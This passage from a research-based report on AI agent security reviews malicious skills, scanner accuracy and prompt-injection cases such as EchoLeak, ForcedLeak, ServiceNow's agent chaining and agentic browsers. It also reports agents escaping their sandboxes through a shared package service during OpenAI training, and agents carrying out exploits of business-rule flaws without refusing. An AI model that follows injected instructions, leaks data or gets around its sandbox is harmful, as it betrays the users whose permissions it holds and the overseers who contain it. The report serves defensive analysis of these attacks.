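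The false alarm rate seems lower on ordinary skills. When SCS scanned ClawHub, it flagged 1,846 skills that the researchers didn't confirm as malicious. Even if all were harmless, they would make up less than 3% of the harmless skills there. The rate may have been higher in the smaller test because many of its harmless skills were among the most installed on ClawHub, and popular skills may do more things that look risky.

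SCS still depends on a language model to read the instructions. It translated 92.5% to 94.5% of 400 sampled steps correctly, depending on the model. If an attack needs two particular steps and errors are independent, SCS has about an 88% chance of translating both correctly at a 94% success rate per step. It can also miss operations outside its list, and files or addresses that a script chooses only when it runs.

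Truong-Le and colleagues combined different kinds of evidence instead. When their system's language models read only the skill itself, they caught 54 of 80 malicious skills and raised false alarms on 21 of 60 harmless ones. With records from a sandbox added, they caught 63 and raised five false alarms. Adding findings from static analysis brought the number caught to 68, still with five false alarms. The sandbox blocked dangerous actions but recorded the skill's requests for them, so the researchers could use an attempted theft as evidence without letting it happen. Because only 60 harmless skills were tested, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 18%.

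Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't always improve it. In the same study, Cisco's scanner flagged 33 of the 60 harmless skills without a model and 40 with Qwen3 8B, a small model, while its detection rate fell from 91% to 85%. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) warns that simple prompts aren't enough to judge a skill's instructions. A model used as a scanner is also open to prompt injection from the skill it reads.

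One way to cope with these errors is to use the scanner only to choose which skills people should review. *SkillScreen* (2026) scores each skill's instructions and sends the highest-scoring skills to a human reviewer. It doesn't cover harm found only in a skill's scripts, which needs a separate check.

### Changes after review

All of these methods examine a skill as it is on the day of the scan. In June 2026, the security firm AIR tested what happens if the content changes later. It wrote a skill described as a way to design a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill instructed the agent to consult the tool's documentation and install what it needed, as a legitimate skill for a new tool might. But the documentation link led to a website that AIR controlled, not Google, and AIR replaced the content there after the skill had passed review.

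Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR put the skill on a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. AIR says that every scanner it tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill as safe, and that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The replacement content was deliberately harmless and collected only the user's email address.

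In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked part of this account three months later. The skill, the pull request that added it and the record of its review were still public on GitHub, which confirms that the skill existed and passed a review. Hoppe found no malicious line in the file, only a link to the wrong domain. The scanner results and the figure of 26,000 agents are AIR's own claims.

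AIR sells a platform that checks skills and other add-ons for agents, so its figures warrant caution. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that took instructions from unverified outside sources. According to *Partnering with Air*, by AIR investor Sequoia Capital, 925 skills relied on dead links, and AIR gained control of about 134,000 agents by registering the addresses.

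Other firms have found similar problems. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) covers Manifold Security's research on web addresses that skill authors had used as examples. These authors may have done nothing wrong except choose an address they didn't control.

A skill's own files can change too. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described Zenity Labs research on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although a download doesn't mean an agent ran the malicious version.

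A company can protect itself against changed files by keeping the copy it reviewed and comparing hashes before each use. This check wouldn't have stopped AIR's skill, because its file never changed. The company would also have to save a copy of every outside page the skill uses, or stop the agent from following the links. SCS might flag a skill that installs whatever an outside page recommends, but it couldn't predict what that page would recommend later.

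### What inspection can establish

The value of a clean scan to a company depends on how common malicious skills are and what kind of attack the company faces. Suppose that 95 of every 10,000 skills are malicious, the share Zhao and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub. At the rates in Guo and colleagues' test, Sentry's scanner would catch about 93 of them but also flag about 2,300 harmless skills, so only about one alert in 26 would be correct. VirusTotal would catch about 84, with about ten false alarms. A skill that passed VirusTotal's scan would have about a 1 in 860 chance of being malicious, compared with about 1 in 105 before the scan.

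That reduction is useful for a check that takes so little effort, but it applies only to attacks like those already on the marketplace. VirusTotal may have known about many of these campaigns before the test. If someone wrote a skill to steal credentials from one company, a detection rate of 9.1% would leave the risk almost unchanged. To catch it, the company would need someone to read the instructions and scripts together and check whether each action fits the skill's purpose. A careful reader might also have noticed that the link in AIR's skill didn't lead to Google.

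Inspection reveals the most about skills that do little. If the Danish VAT skill were two pages of plain text with no scripts or outside links, the bookkeeper could read all of it and keep a fixed copy. The bookkeeper would then know the skill's instructions, but not how the agent would apply them to an invoice the skill's author hadn't anticipated.

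## Harm done through remote services

Most of the malicious skills that researchers have collected end with someone running malware, but the invoice agent could lose its company money without any malware. A thief could write to the company in the Danish supplier's name and give new bank details. If the agent enters them in the supplier's record, the next scheduled payment goes to the thief, even though the mailbox, the accounting service and the bank all work as intended.

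### One harmful request

The agent requests the change with a tool call that gives the supplier's number and the new bank account. The agent is allowed to use this tool and the arguments have the right form, so the harness sends the request to the accounting service with the bookkeeper's access token.

The accounting service runs its own checks. The token is genuine, hasn't expired, belongs to an application the company approved, and permits changes to supplier records. The bank account number has the right length and valid check digits. The service saves the change and correctly logs that the agent made it on the bookkeeper's behalf.

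The request doesn't show why the agent sent it, because the accounting service receives only the tool's arguments, while the thief's email stays in the agent's context. A genuine change of bank by the supplier would produce the same request with a different account number. Antivirus software has no file to examine, and a firewall has no unfamiliar address to block, because the agent contacts this service every day.

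An attacker doesn't need to steal an access token if the agent will send the request for them. A stolen token might even be less useful, since using it from an unfamiliar computer could trigger a security alert.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent often works with the permissions of the person who started it. The harm a text can do therefore depends on the permissions of the person who asks an agent to read it, and the text's writer may have almost none.

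Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security software for online services, demonstrated an attack on ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for internal support requests. Costello created an account that could submit support tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used it to submit a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it. An administrator then asked one of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to categorise the ticket. That agent's job was to read and summarise, but ServiceNow lets agents on the same team call on each other by default, so the first agent brought in a second that could edit records. The agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's own ticket, where the account could read them.

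The agents had used the administrator's permissions throughout. In other tests, Costello got them to grant administrator rights to an ordinary account and to email records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled the whole time.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended. It clarified its documentation but decided against changing the product, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. Customers therefore have to protect themselves through their settings. The attack works only if the agents can use their tools without a person's approval, so AppOmni advises companies to require approval for powerful tools. It also advises them to put agents with different jobs on separate teams.

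Unlike this problem, a second flaw that AppOmni found in ServiceNow was a conventional software bug in how the platform checked identities. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) describes how an outsider who knew only a user's email address could impersonate that user, get past the extra login checks and create an agent with high privileges. On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow patched most of the systems it hosts, and The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The patch fixed the identity check but did not change what an agent does with an administrator's permissions after reading a stranger's ticket.

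### The limits of a sandbox

A sandbox on the bookkeeper's laptop wouldn't stop the agent from changing the bank account, because it needs access to the accounting service to do its job.

A permitted service can also give an agent access to places that the sandbox is supposed to block. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and other organisations, discusses how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal training and evaluation. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but all could use a shared service that supplied software packages and could send requests to the internet. The agents used this service to get around their network restrictions and to exchange messages with each other.

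No outside attacker was involved, and OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards. The paper concludes that the sandbox's boundary was badly drawn, not that no boundary can hold a capable agent. On either view, a sandbox's limits depend on what its permitted services let an agent do.

An attack can steal a user's data without involving the user's machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes ShadowLeak, a since-fixed attack in which the AI provider's own servers sent the request carrying the stolen data. Even a perfect sandbox on the user's computer would not have stopped that request, and the computer might show no trace of it.

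### How private data leaks

Changing a bank account requires a tool that can edit records, but an agent can leak data without one. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker and a way to send data out. The invoice agent has all three as a normal part of its job, since it can read the ledger, receives suppliers' emails and can write to anyone. An attacker who can influence the text it reads could get it to send out private data from the ledger.

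An agent that can only write replies to its own user may still send data to an outsider if a reply contains an image's web address with the data written into it. To display the image, the application requests it from the server at that address, and the server receives the data as part of the address.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability that Aim Labs, a security company's research team, found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. An outsider could exploit it by sending an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and put the most sensitive information into an image address in its answer. The employee's application then requested the image automatically, which sent the information out without the employee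 clicking on anything.

The leak relied on Copilot's permission to search whatever the employee could read. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, writes that the attack could have exposed anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files for it. In this comparison, Copilot is another confused deputy.

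Aim Labs reported the Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers had nothing to install (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*).

EchoLeak's main advance over earlier attacks on AI products was that it needed no click from the user. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which a prompt injection was turned into a working way to steal data from an AI product in use. That claim seems too strong, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, the same assistant, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that attack, an email led Copilot to collect private messages, but the user had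 to click a link to send them out. Willison likewise calls EchoLeak a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

Noma Security found a similar weakness, ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead. This feature lets potential customers fill in a form on a company's public website and adds their answers to its customer database. An outsider could write instructions in the form, and an agent that later read the record might follow them. As Çelebi (2025) explains, the attacker planted a prompt rather than code, although SC Media called the text "nefarious code".

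The agent's access to the database put customers' email addresses, sales plans and older records at risk. The data again left in the address of an image. Salesforce restricted the sites from which its application could load images, but one permitted site's registration had expired, so an attacker could register it and receive the data there.

ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* states that Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025 and that Salesforce introduced a fix on 8 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce took back control of the expired web address and began to enforce a list of trusted ones. These measures block agents from sending data to untrusted web addresses, but they do not stop text in a web form from influencing an agent, so the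 same text might still do harm if the agent can edit records or send email.

### Agents in the browser

A browser agent has unusually broad access because people stay logged in to their email, bank and other accounts. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that an attacker who misleads the agent could reach any of those accounts.

Browsers have two main defences against a malicious website. A sandbox keeps the site away from the user's device, and the same-origin policy keeps it away from other sites. Because of this policy, which dates from 1995, an advertisement embedded in a webmail page can't read the messages around it. An agent that summarises the page may read both the messages and the advertisement. If the advertisement contains instructions and the agent can fill in forms, the agent could copy the messages into a form that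 belongs to the advertiser. The sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because no website has touched the device.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with agents in January and February 2026, using websites they built for the tests. Four gave the agent access to embedded content from other sites and let it act on pages: ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet.

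The full attack worked in only one of the four browsers, ChatGPT Atlas. There, a page could steal text from a site embedded in it, and an embedded site could steal text from the page around it. The second version is more dangerous in practice, because many websites with private information don't let other sites embed them. Claude, Comet and Gemini refused a simple injection, even though the researchers had told them to follow the page's instructions, which a real user would seldom do. In these three browsers, the separation between websites depended on the model's resistance to prompt injection, and the researchers didn't try more sophisticated attacks.

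Agents in all seven browsers could read pages as the logged-in user saw them, though Atlas's Agent Mode first needed the user to switch on a logged-in state. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords shown on screen as dots. Claude for Chrome could run JavaScript on any page, so a successful injection could cause it to run code inside another website.

Some agents could mislead users even without an injected instruction, because they mixed information from different sites in their stored history. An agent that had once read a fake bank website might later give its user the fraudster's phone number as the bank's.

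Brave, Google and Microsoft discussed the findings with the researchers, while OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report. In April 2026, the University of Washington, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner work, said there was no clear way to solve the problem while keeping the browsers' capabilities. Firefox's AI Mode carried the least risk but also had the fewest capabilities. It sent the agent a page's text only when the user clicked a button, and it left out embedded content.

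Models have become more resistant to prompt injection since then, but even a very low attack success rate does not guarantee that an attack will fail. A browser, by contrast, applies the same-origin policy as a fixed rule, so Trail of Bits recommends extending that policy to cover agents.

### Old vulnerabilities in remote services

An agent can also reach any vulnerabilities in the remote service itself. Web companies have begun to offer interfaces that let agents place orders or manage accounts without opening a website. These interfaces might be safer, because they expose fewer operations and a model may refuse a malicious request.

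Yang and Hu's *The Agent in the Middle* (October 2026) tested whether 44 documented vulnerabilities in 12 families of web applications could be exploited through an interface built for agents. The attacker was the agent's own user rather than someone who plants text for the agent to read. The researchers first exploited each vulnerability directly. They then built an agent interface from each application's normal tasks, without looking at the vulnerabilities. They sent the attack through that interface, first with a fixed script and then with an agent, and checked the application itself to see whether the harm had occurred.

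The agents had no access to a command line, files or the open web, and could act only through the interface. A separate component supplied the user's identity and credentials. Claude Code and Codex each reproduced the harm for 40 of the 44 vulnerabilities (91%), and Grok Build for 38 (86%). The four that no agent reproduced needed an operation or input that the interface didn't offer. Grok Build failed on two more because its tool calls were malformed or unfinished, and it also completed fewer legitimate tasks. Refusals prevented none of the harm, even though some requests openly stated the malicious goal.

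Not all of these cases show harm without code, because 18 of the attacks depended on carefully constructed input, which some vulnerable servers may treat as commands. The 15 cases based on faulty business rules are better evidence of such harm. These attacks use validly formed requests that break a rule about who may do what, or in which order, and 14 of the 15 worked with Claude Code. In one, a customer could get a refund without returning the item. The user asked only for the final step, which would have failed on its own. The agent looked up the order and started the return first, and the refund went through.

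The choice of interface affected the share of harms reproduced far more than the choice of agent did. Claude Code reproduced 95% of the harms when the interface exposed each of the application's operations, but only 39% when the interface accepted requests in plain language and a separate model translated them into a limited set of operations. The plain-language interface also supported fewer ordinary tasks, 23 of 50 compared with 46 for the other interface.

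The percentages show that a known flaw can remain after an agent is added, but they don't estimate the risk in real services, because the researchers chose the vulnerabilities and built the interfaces themselves. The reliable remedy is the conventional one of fixing the service, which protects it from both people and agents.

### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real products according to five established security principles:

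- **Least privilege:** each component has only the permissions it needs.
- **Tamper resistance:** attackers can't change the parts of the system that enforce its security.
- **Complete mediation:** the system checks every request against its policy.
- **Secure information flow:** private data can't reach places where it doesn't belong.
- **Human weak link:** the design allows for people's mistakes.

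The paper finds that all eleven attacks violated secure information flow. The table lists the other principles each attack violated. It also roughly indicates whether each attack, as described, needed the agent or another program to run code or commands, which the paper doesn't cover.

| Attack | What happened | Other principles violated | Code or commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email led the assistant to put private messages in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation | None described |
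| ChatGPT memory | A document planted false memories that sent later conversations to an attacker | Tamper resistance | None described |
| ChatGPT Operator | A web page led the agent to copy personal details from a logged-in account | Human weak link | None described |
| Cursor | A support ticket led the coding agent to reveal secret keys | Least privilege | None described |
| Devin, secrets | Planted text led the coding agent to send out secret keys | Least privilege | Works with or without |
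| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation | Borderline |
| Devin, open ports | A website led the coding agent to put its files online | Least privilege | Yes |
| Amp | The coding agent changed its own settings, which let an attacker run commands | Tamper resistance | Yes |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script that took over the user's account | Complete mediation | Yes |
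| Claude Code | Text in a code file led the agent to send out secret keys | Least privilege | Yes |
| AI ClickFix | A web page led the agent to paste a command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link | Yes |

Least privilege was violated in six cases, complete mediation in three, and tamper resistance and human weak link in two each. These counts depend partly on judgement. For instance, the paper's description of the Cursor attack lists four principles, but its summary marks two. Secure information flow may appear in every case because the paper interprets it broadly. For the open ports attack, it counts Devin's acceptance of instructions from an unknown source as a violation.

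Five of the eleven attacks needed code or commands, four apparently didn't, and two don't fit either group. The five aren't all clear cases. In one, Claude Code ran only an ordinary network command that was already on the machine and that its developers had allowed it to run without asking permission.

The sample is small and probably leans towards coding agents. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, and five involve coding agents, which normally have access to a command line. The invoice agent has no such access, so an attacker who misled it would have to act through the mailbox, the accounting service and the currency converter.

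## How much still depends on running code

Many agents have access to a command line. Coding agents use one to build and test programs, and OpenClaw can run commands on its owner's computer. Failures in such agents can come from code execution as well as from language and remote capabilities. Researchers have reported hundreds of ordinary flaws in agent software, and attackers can exploit some of them to run code without influencing the model.

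The claim also confuses how an attack starts with what the attacker gains. An attack that starts with language can still give the attacker code execution or remote capabilities, for example when an injected sentence leads an agent to install malware. Conversely, the identity flaw that AppOmni found in ServiceNow was a bug in ordinary code, but it gave an outsider another user's permissions rather than a way to run code.

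### Three kinds of failure

One way to classify an attack is by whether it would still work if the model ignored everything the attacker wrote. If it would, the cause is a conventional software flaw. For example, an attacker might send a malformed request straight to a tool server, which then runs part of the request as a command.

If the attack depends on the model, the next question is whether a machine ran code or commands the attacker chose. When a thief's email leads the invoice agent to change a supplier's bank details, no such code runs, and language alone causes the harm. Failures without an attacker, such as the unwanted subscription renewal, also belong in this language-only category. When a web page leads a coding agent to install a package that steals login keys, language has led to code execution.

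Some flaws can be described as either software bugs or agent failures. Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, used to pass some arguments to Git without checking them, so a caller could make it run other commands. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) points out that an attacker could exploit this directly by controlling the program that sends the requests, or indirectly by planting text that leads an agent to supply the harmful arguments. Anthropic's fix checks the arguments, which protects against both attacks.

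### Vulnerabilities in MCP software

Microsoft counts 99 vulnerabilities published in 2025 for MCP-related software, all of them in the CVE list, a public, numbered catalogue of known software flaws.

He and colleagues show how much such a count depends on the rules for what to include. They searched the catalogue for MCP entries from January 2025 to February 2026 and got 119 results, or 108 after removing duplicates and invalid entries. In 72 of these, the description didn't refer to the Model Context Protocol. MCP is also a common abbreviation in chip packaging, industrial control systems and the Linux operating system. They dropped eight more entries that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

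Only 17 of the 24 date from 2025, compared with Microsoft's 99. Microsoft doesn't explain how it counted, so its figure may include unrelated entries. He et al. may also have been too strict, and they don't claim their list is complete.

All 24 are flaws in software, because the researchers treated prompt injection as a separate problem. Eleven let an attacker run code, seven of them through command injection. Another five let a caller reach files outside the permitted folder. The rest include missing access checks, a secret key written into the code, and two flaws that could let a malicious web page contact a server on the user's machine.

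In 18 of the 24 cases, the software failed to check its input properly, much as in SQL injection. Vendors and researchers rated 21 of the cases as high or critical in severity. He et al. suggest that the ratings are high because MCP servers often have broad access to files and databases, but people may also be more likely to report serious flaws than minor ones.

### Plugin4Shell

Plugin4Shell, which the security firm AIR disclosed in September 2026, didn't require an attacker to persuade a model either. It affected four widely used coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Users of these agents install plug-ins from marketplaces, and a marketplace can "pin" a plug-in by recording the hash of the version that reviewers approved. The agent should then install only that version, even if the author later changes the code.

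None of the four agents checked that the version it installed was the pinned one. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, someone who controlled a plug-in's code repository could get the agent to install different code while the pin still appeared to work. The user didn't have to click anything or choose a suspicious plug-in. The new code ran with the user's access to files and internal systems.

The fix is one line of code that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ (Constantin, 2026). By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, but Microsoft had not. Google said it wouldn't fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. A marketplace can't fully solve the problem for its users, because the missing check belongs in the agent.

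Plugin4Shell is a real flaw and an ordinary software bug, but some of AIR's claims about it are too broad. AIR sells a competing marketplace that it says was unaffected. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, although attackers had already spread hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub. Its figure of "millions of agents affected" counts exposed agents, whether or not anyone attacked them.

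### Flaws reported in OpenClaw

An audit shortly after OpenClaw's launch in January 2026 found 512 vulnerabilities, according to Microsoft. One allowed an attacker to run code remotely after a single click by hijacking a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that two programs can keep exchanging messages. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet. Attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 of these through known code execution flaws.

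Other counts for OpenClaw are very different. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers 470 security advisories, while *ASTELD* mentions just over 100 advisories and at least ten CVEs in public trackers. Different rules for combining records explain part of the gap. For example, an audit might list several weak points separately where one advisory covers them all.

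*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown by type of weakness. The researchers used two language models to search more than 25,000 Reddit posts written between January and July 2026, and the models flagged 1,218 that might concern security. The researchers reviewed these by hand and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues that OpenClaw's GitHub project had labelled as security-related.

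Two people then labeled each report using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software weaknesses, and a third settled disagreements. A report could receive several labels. The researchers assigned 521 labels of 59 types and sorted them into eight categories.

| Category | Labels | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | The agent has overly broad permissions, or strangers can reach its controls |
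| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Private chats, files or keys appear in replies, logs or public interfaces |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text influences the model, or a program fails to check its input |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | A skill, plug-in or installed package runs unsafe code |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | The software stores passwords or keys without enough protection |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | A service accepts connections that it should block |
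| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | The agent repeats a task without limit and runs up costs |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Logs, alerts or approvals are missing |

These labels describe what people reported, not vulnerabilities that the researchers confirmed. Some posts are warnings about what might happen. In the post that gave the paper its title, for example, a Reddit user describes what a malicious email "could" do. The Reddit posts received about two labels each and the GitHub issues about one, so Reddit posts made up 47% of the reports but received 63% of the labels. This gives users' worries more weight than developers' findings.

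The categories also don't separate language problems from code problems. The Reddit posts under "Injection" mostly concern prompt injection, while the GitHub issues more often concern programs that fail to check their input. An access flaw or an injected instruction can also lead to running code, so the 11.7% for "Execution" doesn't measure how many failures involve it.

### How an agent makes familiar flaws worse

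Akhond and colleagues describe six ways an agent can make a conventional weakness more harmful. Outside text enters the same context as the user's instructions, so a failure to check input can affect the agent's decisions as well as its data. The agent's tools may also have broader permissions than the task needs. One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and then found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

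An agent can spread secrets because what it reads stays in its context. In an example the researchers reconstructed from a user's report, someone asks the agent to debug a project on their computer. The agent opens a settings file that contains access keys, which may then appear in its reply. A conventional debugging program could read the same file, but it would not normally put the keys in a message.

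Skills and plug-ins inherit the agent's permissions, so a weakness in one can affect everything the agent can reach. An agent that runs all day can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. One user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. If the software keeps poor logs or doesn't ask for approval, the user may not be able to find out what happened.

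The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how much worse any of these mechanisms makes a flaw. The researchers inferred the mechanisms from their categories and didn't count how often each one occurred. They conclude that OpenClaw's problems "are not isolated implementation bugs", but many may have ordinary fixes. Of the 180 GitHub issues, 137 were closed when the researchers collected them, although developers sometimes close an issue without fixing it.

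### How skills lead to code execution

Early add-ons for language models fit the idea of language and remote capabilities quite well. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, ran entirely on their providers' servers. Skills moved some of that work back to the user's machine. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the same skill may run in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full permissions in Claude Code.

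One threat taxonomy contains 19 scenarios in seven categories, from skills with misleading names to instructions that spread between agents. Three involve code execution and differ in where the harmful code is when someone reviews the skill.

A bundled script is already in the skill's folder, so a reviewer or scanner can examine it. The agent often runs the script without examining it and receives only the output, which may look normal even if the script has done something else. In a demonstration by Cato CTRL, a research team at a security company, a skill presented as a GIF maker downloaded and ran ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent.

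A skill's dependencies can change while its own files stay the same. When a skill's script relies on an outside package without specifying a version, the computer installs whichever version is current. If an attacker later publishes a malicious version, the skill will install it. The malicious code may not exist yet when the skill is reviewed. Skill authors can easily prevent this by specifying an exact version of every package.

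A skill can make an agent fetch code at run time without containing a script. Its written instructions tell the agent to download a program from a web address and run it, and whoever controls the address can change the program after the review. Pinning package versions doesn't prevent this, because the download doesn't go through a package registry. This scenario depends on language more than the others, since the agent has to follow a written instruction to run the program.

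In four of the seven skill-related incidents that Li and colleagues examine, an agent ran a malicious script or package. These were the GIF converter, two large campaigns that stole passwords and keys, and a demonstration of a changed dependency. A fifth involved two conventional flaws in Claude Code, which Anthropic has patched. One let a project's settings run commands before the user agreed to trust the project. The remaining two were AIR's Stitch skill and a skill that sent a project's entire code to an outside server. It is unclear from the accounts of these two whether the agent ran any new code.

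Vulnerability databases also list attacks that use natural language to get code to run. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) cites more than 30 CVEs in major coding assistants, with attacks that could run arbitrary code or steal passwords.

### Estimating the shares

No public data reliably show how often each kind of failure occurs. Estimates vary widely across the samples that researchers have described in enough detail to classify, largely because the researchers chose their cases in different ways.

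| Sample | Language alone | Language leads to code | Conventional flaw | Unclear | How the cases were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 MCP vulnerabilities | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | Published flaws in software |
| Eleven attacks on agent products | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Mostly one researcher's work on prompt injection |
| 703 malicious skills from ClawHub | Not known | At least 607 | 0 | Up to 96 | Known campaigns and other skills by the same accounts |
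| Seven skill-related incidents | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Incidents with different root causes |

The 607 ClawHub skills are those with a fake prerequisite. We can't tell from the seven incidents which causes are common, because Li and colleagues chose the incidents for variety. Their taxonomy also excludes defects in agent software, unless a skill triggers them.

The CVE list overrepresents conventional flaws because an entry normally describes a fault in a particular product. A missing check fits that format well, but an agent's decision to trust an email often doesn't. Companies may also deny that there is a fault, as ServiceNow did over the copied ticket and four organisations did over poisoned tool descriptions. Such findings are less likely to become entries, even when someone has demonstrated the harm. Studies of bugs in agent frameworks have a similar bias.

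Studies that look for persuasion have the opposite bias. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, most commonly prompt injection. But a vulnerable skill isn't necessarily malicious, and Zhao and colleagues confirmed a far smaller share of skills on ClawHub as malicious.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports the results of a study that looked for both kinds of problem in the same collection of MCP servers. The study found conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 583 servers and tool poisoning in 5.5% of a random sample of 83. The difference is too small to show which is more common, because the 5.5% represents only four or five servers, and the true share the scanner would flag could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

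Even that range may be far too high for actual attacks. If 5.5% of servers were poisoned, Kraishan's later search should have found more than 200, but it found none. The two scanners probably used different definitions of tool poisoning, and the earlier one may have flagged harmless descriptions.

Better estimates would require a representative sample of incidents, with a record of what each agent had read and whether any new code ran. The shares would still depend on which agents were in the sample. A sample with many coding agents would probably contain far more cases of code execution than a sample of agents like the invoice agent.

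## Controls on what can influence an agent

Most of the attacks described so far start with text that the agent reads. A company can keep some of that text out, screen or mark what it lets in, or track where each value came from and limit how the agent may use it. Keeping text out and screening it make attacks less likely. Tracking can rule out particular harms, but it also stops the agent from doing some legitimate work.

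### Inventories, signatures and pinned wording

A company has to know what text its agent reads before it can review that text. Microsoft recommends an inventory of software components that covers plug-ins, MCP servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions. For the invoice agent, the list would include its standing instructions, every tool definition from its three providers, and the Danish VAT skill with any outside pages it links to.

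The company can then pin each text, as marketplaces do with plug-ins, and check it against the pinned version each time the server sends it. But standard MCP clients typically approve a tool once, often by its name, and don't verify the full definition again, according to *ETDI* (2025), which proposes a more secure way to define tools. If the provider rewrites the description but keeps the name and version number, the user may not be asked to approve the tool again. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, traces the problem to the protocol, which had no built-in way to verify that a definition was unchanged.

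Providers often change their tool descriptions, so pinning can delay many harmless updates until someone reviews them. Showing reviewers only the changed sentences would help. Pinning a description also doesn't prevent a remote server's behavior from changing, since the provider could keep the wording and change the code.

A signature, by contrast, shows who published a release. The publisher signs each release with a private key, and the host stores the matching public key and uses it to verify later releases. This would stop an impostor who had taken over the currency firm's web address but not its key. However, *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that a valid signature does not show how the software treats the data it receives. A release that contains a hidden routine or a compromised library will still pass verification if the firm signed it.

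Even careful review before installation has limits. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a skill for sending email, whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. The safe version's written instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, while the malicious version's tell it to copy a password from the context. Because the code is identical, a review of the code alone must reach the same verdict on both. *PACE* proves that a sound review process limited to the code can't exempt either version from checks while the agent runs.

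The proof doesn't apply to a reviewer who reads the instructions and notices the difference. But an attacker may be able to hide the difference from the reviewer by rewording the instructions. A reviewer who relies on the skill's description is also relying on text the attacker wrote.

### Screening and marking outside text

The harness can mark outside text, for example by putting it between XML tags, so that the model is more likely to treat it as data. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder. But the model can still follow an instruction between the tags.

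Screening is meant to catch malicious text before the model reads it. The simplest screen is a list of forbidden phrases, but David C warns that rewording can defeat it. He also advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk.

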